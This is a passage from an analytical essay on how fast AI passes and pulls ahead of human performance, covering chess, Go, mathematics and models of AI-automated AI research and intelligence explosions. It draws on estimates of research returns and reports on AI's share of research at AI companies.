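| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2418 | 2795 | −377 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 2851 | +51 |
| 2014 | Komodo 7.0 | 3295 | 2882 | +413 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3586 | 2882 | +704 |

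Chess 4.6 ran on a mainframe, which helps explain why its rating is higher than those of the small chess computers that led the list in the 1980s. Hardware also explains how the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could lose to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, when his rating was far above that of any program on the Swedish list. Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Kasparov's rating at the time as 2795.

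Deep Blue's narrow win over six games does not prove that it was the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when Rybka's rating passed the human record. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005.

Chess growth rates from before 1997 would have predicted most of what followed. Between 1985 and 1997, the top program gained about 49 rating points a year and the leading human about seven. If both trends had continued, programs would have drawn level in 2006 and led by 730 points in 2023. The actual lead in 2023 was 704. Trends measured from 1989 also give 2006 as the year of parity, but they predict a 2023 lead of 829 points, so the close match is partly luck.

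AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the rise in chess programs' Elo ratings from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line. The largest departure was a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress, partly because the association that rated the programs had begun using faster computers. Nothing unusual happened as programs passed the highest human rating.

The lead has grown more slowly since then. It widened by about 450 points per decade between 2006 and 2014 and by about 320 per decade between 2014 and 2023. In the last three years of the list, the top rating rose by only 13 points. Programs that rarely lose to each other have little room to gain rating points, so the slowdown could be due as much to the rating scale as to slower improvement in the programs.

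These later ratings come from games between programs, so they measure the lead over people only indirectly. Handicap matches against people measure it more directly but less precisely. In 2008, the grandmaster Vadim Milov narrowly beat Rybka when it played without one of its pawns and let him move first. In 2020, Komodo gave up two pawns against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and won five games and drew three. The games against Nakamura were faster, which favours a computer, but Komodo's win with a larger handicap still suggests that the gap had widened. But when Komodo gave up a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon, it lost 5–1.

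### How long people could still help

For some years after programs overtook the best chess players, a person working with a program could beat a program alone. "Freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any help they liked, and players called a human-computer team a "centaur". Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that centaurs consistently took first place in eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The human made the final decision on each move, and a good human partner knew where the program was weak.

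Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, found a less clear advantage for freestyle players in the quality of their moves. Regan compared play in those tournaments with play by programs from the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the programs' errors.

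Centaurs still had a small lead in 2014. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that after 18 of 29 rounds they had scored 53½ points against 42½ for programs playing alone. This was a lead of about 40 Elo points, when programs were rated more than 400 points above the highest human rating on record. Two equally strong sides would produce a result at least this uneven about one time in 14, and the centaurs had the advantage of the white pieces in 54 of the 96 games.

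By 2017 neither centaurs nor players who used programs alone had a clear lead. Among those who had played nearly every round, interim ratings that a participant published in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* put two players who used programs alone narrowly ahead of three centaurs, with only 13 points separating all five. Some of the labels were wrong and most games were draws, so the ranking shows little more than that the two groups were close.

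The economist Tyler Cowen suggested in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) that centaurs, teams of humans and chess programs, would soon lose their advantage over programs alone. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that programs had for years been too strong for human help to make sense. Centaurs used to choose between programs that disagreed, and a program now does that too. The centaurs' advantage therefore lasted at least eight years after 2006, but probably no more than about a decade.

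People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating opponents by finding moves whose value the programs of the time could not calculate. Edwards, who had just won the world championship, thought newer programs based on neural networks had almost ended such opportunities.

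An experiment by Shoresh and Loewenstein suggests why human help stopped working. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players and has a rating of about 1900, with versions of Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program picked between them. When the partners were similar in strength, Maia alone scored 40 percent against a fixed opponent and Leela alone scored 35 percent. With a third program that had learned when to pick each partner's move, the team scored 54 percent.

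As Leela became stronger, the benefit shrank and then disappeared. Yet a chooser that could simulate the rest of the game still improved the team's results considerably, even when the partners were very unequal. The weaker partner had valuable moves, but no realistic chooser could pick them out reliably.

### Go

Go programs spent decades well below the best players and then passed them quickly. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), they took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 19 months later, in May 2017. In between, in March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the era. In chess, a computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and the program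 Rybka reached a rating of 2902 18 years later, in 2006.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee four games to one. A later program, AlphaZero, used much the same method to reach superhuman level within 24 hours in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

Human players improved by studying the machines. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to estimate how much each of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 helped or hurt the player's chances. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in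 *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, make a similar case for chess, using 2.8 million decisions by elite players.

These improvements did not close the gap. Chess ratings allow a rough comparison. Between 2006 and 2023, the human record rose by 31 points and the top program's rating by 684. AI Impacts thinks the human record would probably have been lower if players had not learned from programs, in which case the gap would have grown slightly faster.

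### How long machines take to cross the human range

AI Impacts has timed the same crossing in English draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020) and in StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). It has also timed the crossing for programs that classify photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images (AI Impacts, 2020).

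| Field | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

The starting dates are uncertain. For chess, AI Impacts relied on a graph that put a program at beginner level in 1957, but could not find the data behind it. A better-documented starting point is 1968, when the program Mac Hack VI had a rating of 1529, close to the average for American tournament players. Programs took another 29 years to beat the world champion in a match, and 38 years from 1968 to pass the human rating record.

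The choice of cases matters more than the dates. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by AI Impacts, quotes the original brief to study "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans". A skill that AI has been slowly improving at for 60 years without surpassing humans would not qualify. The list therefore leaves out the slowest cases and any field where AI has stalled. It can show how long AI took when it succeeded, but not how often it succeeds.

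Four of the five cases in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* are games, and the fifth is the diagnosis of an eye disease. Games have fixed rules, clear winners and long records of human performance, which make progress easier to measure and usually easier to achieve.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is a broader field than any game, and AI moved through much of its human range in little more than a year.

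| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 points out of 42 | 42 points out of 42 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 percent in July | 97.6 percent in September |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unproved since 1859 | Proved in November |

In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

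Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of the test. When Tier 4 launched 14 months earlier, the best score was about 5 percent.

The rise from 5 to 97.6 percent equals a gain of about 1,150 Elo points on the chess rating scale, if each problem counts as an opponent of fixed strength. The top chess program's rating rose by about as much from 1997 to 2023. The comparison is loose, because the problems vary in difficulty and Epoch AI revised the test between the two scores.

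Neither test can show what happened next. A system that barely solved all six Olympiad problems would get 42 points, and so would one that could solve problems far beyond any human contestant. A nearly perfect score shows that AI has reached the level of the questions. If people can also reach that level, the score shows that AI has matched them, but it can't measure a growing lead.

Unsolved problems do not have this limit, because solving one goes beyond what anyone has done before. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for 167 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

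So the proof came from a human-computer team, like the centaurs' victories in chess. It took mathematics past anything people had achieved alone, but a growth rate cannot be calculated from a single result. To measure one, researchers would have to choose a list of open problems in advance, then count over several years the problems that AI solved and those that people solved without it.

### Where machines stopped near human level

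Sometimes the task leaves no room to improve. Draughts programs passed the best humans in 1994, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A program that never makes a losing move cannot get better by that standard, but AI Impacts notes that it could still get better at exploiting weaker players' mistakes.

Chess may have a similar ceiling. Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with a margin of two, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong correspondence events now regularly end without a win. If near-perfect players almost always draw, a better program will get only slightly better results, even if it finds good moves sooner or with less computation.

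When AI Impacts studied StarCraft in 2020, there was no apparent limit to how well it could be played, but programs had reached only a high professional level. Of the cases AI Impacts listed, this comes closest to progress stalling just below the best humans. It is weak evidence that the game itself was the obstacle, since progress also depends on continued funding.

Human examples can also hold AI back. Maia, a chess program designed to play like a person, learned only from human games and plays at about the level of a strong amateur. Leela and AlphaZero play chess without that limit because they learned from the results of their own games. In ImageNet, the limit comes from scoring programs against labels that people supplied. A program that correctly identifies an object they mislabelled loses a mark.

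AI is therefore more likely to pass people by a wide margin in fields where it can practise and find out whether it succeeded. This fits Ord's suggestion that performance might level off in those where a computer cannot check the answers.

### From one skill to general ability

Chess supports the claim that machines can pull further ahead of people after matching them, even without improving themselves. The machines' lead grew for at least 17 years because programmers kept finding improvements while human players had only small gains left to make. Go also supports the claim, but over a shorter period. In mathematics, machines have not yet produced enough results beyond the human range to test it.

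This result applies only partly to intellectual work in general, because chess needs a single skill and research needs many. Chess programs beat every champion for more than a decade before any AI could write a competent essay, so AI can be far ahead of people in one field and have almost no ability in others. Progress in the fastest-improving skill is therefore weak evidence of when AI will be able to do research alone.

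In chess, a program also competes with only one person. Overtaking humanity in research is harder than beating a world champion because a thousand scientists can each study a different problem, while a thousand grandmasters working together would not play a thousand times better than one.

Other differences favour a larger lead in research. Research has no known equivalent of a drawn game between perfect players, so a research lead could keep growing long after a chess lead would have stopped. AI that is good at research can also help to improve AI, whereas a better chess program never helped its programmers write the next one.

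## How AI that does AI research changes its own doubling time

AI that helps build better AI can shorten its own doubling time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an extreme case, which Ord describes as an instructive model despite its practical obstacles.

Suppose AI systems take over the engineering work that makes computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. Whenever computers double in speed, the AI engineers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds four years:

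2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

In the model, computers are eight times as fast after three and a half years, and in the next six months they pass every finite speed. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The model must stop matching the real world by the four-year mark at the latest.

Solomonoff's sum requires every doubling to take the same amount of work, but improvements usually get harder to find, as they have for computer chips. AI research can therefore keep speeding itself up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

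Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same computers can then run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. The table shows what happens if the number of papers needed for each doubling stays the same, as Solomonoff assumed, or rises at various rates.

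| Papers needed for successive doublings | Length of successive doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 months |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Infinite after 8 months |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth keeps slowing down |

Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Because the computers in this model never change, AI progress would then be speeding itself up through better software alone, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

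### The research-feedback equation

The usual mathematical version adapts the equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology as a whole. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = α × E^λ / A^β

As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for improvements getting harder to find. While people do all the research, better software does not add to E. Once AI does all of it, the amount of labour depends on how many AI researchers the available computers can run:

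E = C × A

Here C is computing power and A is the efficiency with which the software uses it. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Putting this into the growth equation gives

growth rate of A = α × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

A now appears only once on the right, with the exponent λ − β. If computing power stays fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

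Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is roughly how many times AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, fully automated research accelerates. In the toy model, r is about 1.7 if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, exactly 1 if it takes twice as many, and about 0.63 if it takes three times as many.

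Below, r always means the ratio λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but they are otherwise different numbers. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the ratio is 0.31 and Ord's exponent is −0.65.

### Progress with r above and below 1

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the previous one (2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76). They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements make training more efficient. The next three doublings then take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months.

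For progress to become ten times faster, software has to double log2(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the time required is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) = about 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Without any acceleration, software would have doubled fewer than four times in those 17 months and become about 14 times better instead of 512 times better. If the pattern continued, software quality would become infinite two months later, so the equation must fail before then.

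The value of λ, 1.40, is high, because duplicated work should keep it at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. A lower λ would slow the acceleration. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, each doubling would take 82 percent as long as the last, and progress would become ten times faster after about 23 months. With λ at 0.75, that would take about two and a half years. So the ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

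On the other hand, the starting pace may be too slow, because Chan and colleagues begin with today's doubling time even though full automation would suddenly add an enormous workforce. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. By comparison, thousands of people do research at the leading companies.

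The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computation to run than today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of a human expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though later efficiency gains would soon increase their output. Forethought's rough guess is that AI software might double every month or two once AI can do all AI research. With a starting doubling time of one month, Chan and colleagues' example would reach a tenfold speed-up in less than four months.

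If r is below 1, progress slows, but it can still be fast for some time. Forethought ignores duplicated work and compares two cases in which the first doubling takes a month.

| Doubling | Length if r = 0.7 | Length if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |

With r at 0.7, AI software still becomes about 30 times better in the first ten months. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so AI's doubling time would take about 50 years to exceed that of the number of human researchers, which is 17.7 years. By then, 18 doublings would have made AI software about 260,000 times better with no improvement in hardware, while the number of human researchers would have grown about sevenfold. AI can therefore pull very far ahead of people even if its research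 does not set off an intelligence explosion.

### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can estimate r before AI can do research alone, because humans also find improvements harder to make over time. If software doubled three times while cumulative research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Both quantities are difficult to measure.

Forethought relies mainly on work by Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. For computer vision, the central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best plan within given limits), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson give these four less weight than computer vision because they are less relevant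 to the most advanced AI.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for Epoch AI in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published each year as a proxy for research effort, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. They combined these counts with estimates of how quickly software in each field had improved, and calculated the best-fitting values of λ and β.

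Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so they included both accelerating and slowing progress. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates from all three fields to get the λ and β in their example, which leaves out this uncertainty.

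Paper counts are a poor measure of the work behind a language model. Language models use residual connections, which pass information between layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research. Counting only papers about language misses that research, while counting all AI papers includes much that is unrelated to language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that properly counting outside research would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside the companies.

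They also estimated r from OpenAI data alone, for 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting computing power at two-thirds and staff at one-third, research input doubled about 1.7 times a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings, which gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

That result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates sixfold annual growth, which raises r to about 1.6 when combined with the same figures for research input. Estimates of how fast AI software has improved therefore differ enough to change the prediction from slowing down to accelerating.

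Chan and colleagues point out another reason why estimates of r could be too high. Computing power grew rapidly during the years covered by the data, and some software improvements work well only with a lot of it. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the progress attributed to research may therefore have depended on growth in computing power, and would be harder to repeat if that growth stopped.

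The estimates are also for the efficiency of training AI. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the efficiency of running it, which determines how many AI researchers there can be. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents, and including these could raise r. Counting gains in ability could also raise it if one brilliant AI researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could.

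The estimates make an r above 1 plausible but do not establish it. Most come from Epoch AI and use similar methods, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were more independent. Under one of Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, limits on computing power for experiments could bring every estimate below 1, although Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results from two versions of their model. Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from controlled experiments than from further analysis of old data. For example, a company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve the software.

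Even a precise estimate of r would describe only the past, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. Economists also developed the equation for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve growth of many orders of magnitude in a few years.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

The research-feedback equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped researchers find the next. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because developers have to design and train a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

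If every round takes at least three months, at most four can finish each year. Each adds a finite amount to AI's ability, so that ability is still finite on any given date, however large the gains become. It could become infinite only if infinitely many rounds finished before some date, which requires the time per round to shrink towards zero.

The doubling time also has to shrink quickly enough for growth to become infinite in a finite time. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Ten rounds finish within three years, 30 within four and 82 within five, but infinitely many would take forever. If the second round instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on, infinitely many rounds finish in less than 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same difference in a version of Solomonoff's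 model. Growth becomes infinite if the speed of successive machines rises with the square of the number of generations, but not if it rises in direct proportion to that number.

If the rounds do shorten fast enough, the gain from each one can stay the same or even get smaller, as long as the gains would eventually add up to more than any fixed amount.

With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential. In the original equation, any such growth becomes infinite by a definite date. Once Ord takes the generations into account, the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

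A falling doubling time does not reveal which kind of growth is happening, because it combines how long a round takes with how much it achieves:

doubling time = generation time / log2(improvement factor)

A six-month round that makes AI four times better has a doubling time of three months, as does a three-month round that makes it twice as good. The table compares two hypothetical AI programmes whose doubling times match in every round. One doubles AI's ability each round, and each round takes half as long as the one before. The other always takes six months per round but makes larger and larger gains.

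| Round | Doubling time in both programmes | Shorter rounds: months elapsed | Shorter rounds: ability | Larger gains: months elapsed | Larger gains: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 months | 9 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 10.5 | 8 | 18 | 128 |
| 4 | 0.75 months | 11.25 | 16 | 24 | 32,768 |

Ability would become infinite after 12 months in the programme with shorter rounds. In the programme with larger gains, it would be only eight times its original level by then, and although it would grow more than 30,000-fold in two years, it would never become infinite. Both programmes have the same doubling time in each round, so doubling times alone can't distinguish them.

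Ord adds that even detailed measurements over a limited period cannot show whether AI's ability would become infinite, because that depends on what happens in all later rounds. Suppose ability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Growth is accelerating, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability never becomes infinite. Evidence that r is above 1 still makes an explosion more likely. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times as well.

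Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software that organises its own work in seconds, while finding a better way to train models takes months and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement cover only a small part of AI development, so they would probably soon run out unless the slower kinds continued too. Ord therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases that affect the doubling time.

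| Phase | What happens | AI's doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do all the research | Constant |
| 1 | AI takes over more of it and rounds get shorter | Falling |
| 2 | AI does all the research, at close to the shortest possible generation time | Constant, but much shorter than before |
| 3 | AI approaches a ceiling on its abilities | Rising |

Growth is faster than exponential only in phase 1. Chan and colleagues give an example of how a minimum round length might limit the acceleration. If each round doubles the quality of the software and takes at least a month, the acceleration ends after about 15 months, when progress is four and a half times as fast as at the start. But the software still doubles in quality every month after that, which makes it about 4,000 times better each year.

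So Ord's correction mainly rules out infinite growth, and AI could still grow fast enough to leave people far behind. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade's progress would take a year. AI's doubling time would fall once, to a tenth of its former length, and then stay there.

### How much AI research AI does today

For now AI does only part of the research, so the feedback is weaker than in the equation. Doubling the quality of AI software at most doubles the amount of research labour that AI contributes, and doesn't change the amount that humans contribute.

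If human and AI labour add together, and human labour and computing power stay fixed, better software alone can keep progress accelerating only when AI supplies more than 1/r of total research labour. With r at 1.39, that threshold is 72 percent. It is 53 percent if r is 1.9 and 83 percent if r is 1.2. If r is below 1, no share is large enough. AI can speed up research long before it reaches the threshold, but until then, further acceleration depends on AI taking over more tasks, or on growth in staff and computing power.

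Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software as of May 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, the share was in the low single digits in January 2025. The share of code overstates AI's part in research as a whole, because researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and work out what the results mean.

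Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a broader measure. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the estimate.

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including internal messages and documents.
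2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the work in these categories and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone.

At the level where AI leads, it does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. More than 90 percent of the work reached at least the level where AI collaborates with people, but Claude did none of it entirely alone.

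The rise since February is large, but the exact percentage is uncertain. Claude both investigated the work and rated it, so the same misjudgement could affect both steps. The percentage also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If AI instantly did 26 percent of every researcher's job and nothing else, research effort would rise by only 35 percent. The true gain could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because people have to check what AI produces.

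In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

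METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast overall, AI alone would make it about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

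Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

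Making researchers faster does not speed up progress by the same factor, since they may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as making researchers work about 40 times as fast, but guesses that five times as fast would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, surveys of how much more staff get done are a poor guide to AI's doubling time.

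Doubling times can also shorten for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code at the time, so a new training method is a more likely explanation than automated research.

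Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. AI still fails at some of the work. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 could not complete some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. From the recent trend in time horizons, Chan and colleagues tentatively project that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months.

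## What could slow or stop AI's growth

The trend that would have AI doing months-long research projects by 2028 could break before then, but it would have to slow a great deal for people to keep up. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do, doubles every 3.6 months, while the supply of human researchers doubles every 17.7 years. AI's doubling time would have to become 59 times as long to match. The comparison is rough because one figure measures task length and the other counts people, but AI research effort would also double every 3.6 months if running costs kept falling tenfold a year and the supply of chips stopped growing.

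### How much slowing the argument can bear

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that total research effort would still speed up after a 100-fold slowdown, but this is wrong if every doubling takes 100 times as long. AI would then grow by only 3.3 percent a year, more slowly than the number of human researchers. With a 50-fold slowdown, AI would grow by 6.7 percent a year, enough to catch up eventually.

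Progress may also slow gradually. In the table below, AI starts at 1 percent of human research effort and its first doubling takes 3.6 months, while human effort grows by 4 percent a year. The last column gives the returns to research effort, r, that would produce the same pattern if AI did all AI research and no work were duplicated.

| Each doubling of AI effort takes | Time to parity | AI's highest share of human effort | Equivalent r |
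|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 2 years | No limit | 1 |
| 10 percent longer than the last | 2.7 years | About 80 million times | 0.88 |
| 50 percent longer than the last | 11 years | 2.7 times | 0.63 |
| Twice as long as the last | Never | 30 percent | 0.5 |

In the third row, people would catch up with AI after about 110 years if human growth lasted that long. A single tenfold slowdown would delay parity from two years to 24 but wouldn't prevent it. A slowdown that compounds can prevent parity altogether, so the most serious obstacles are those that get stronger as AI improves.

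### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. More efficient software lets a company run more of these systems on the same chips, but the company still has to train trial models to find out which ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats computing power for experiments, for running AI and for training it as separate inputs, any of which could run short.

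Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. They then estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies shift between staff and computing power when the relative price changes. An elasticity of 2 means that when staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, a company uses 2 percent more computing power per employee. Each input can largely replace the other if the elasticity is above 1, but a shortage of either holds research back if it is below 1.

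The first version of the model counts all the computing power that companies use for research, and gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, abundant AI labour could make up for scarce computing power, for instance by designing better experiments. The second version counts only how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grew, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

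If the second version is right, better software alone can set off an explosion only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong for that reason.

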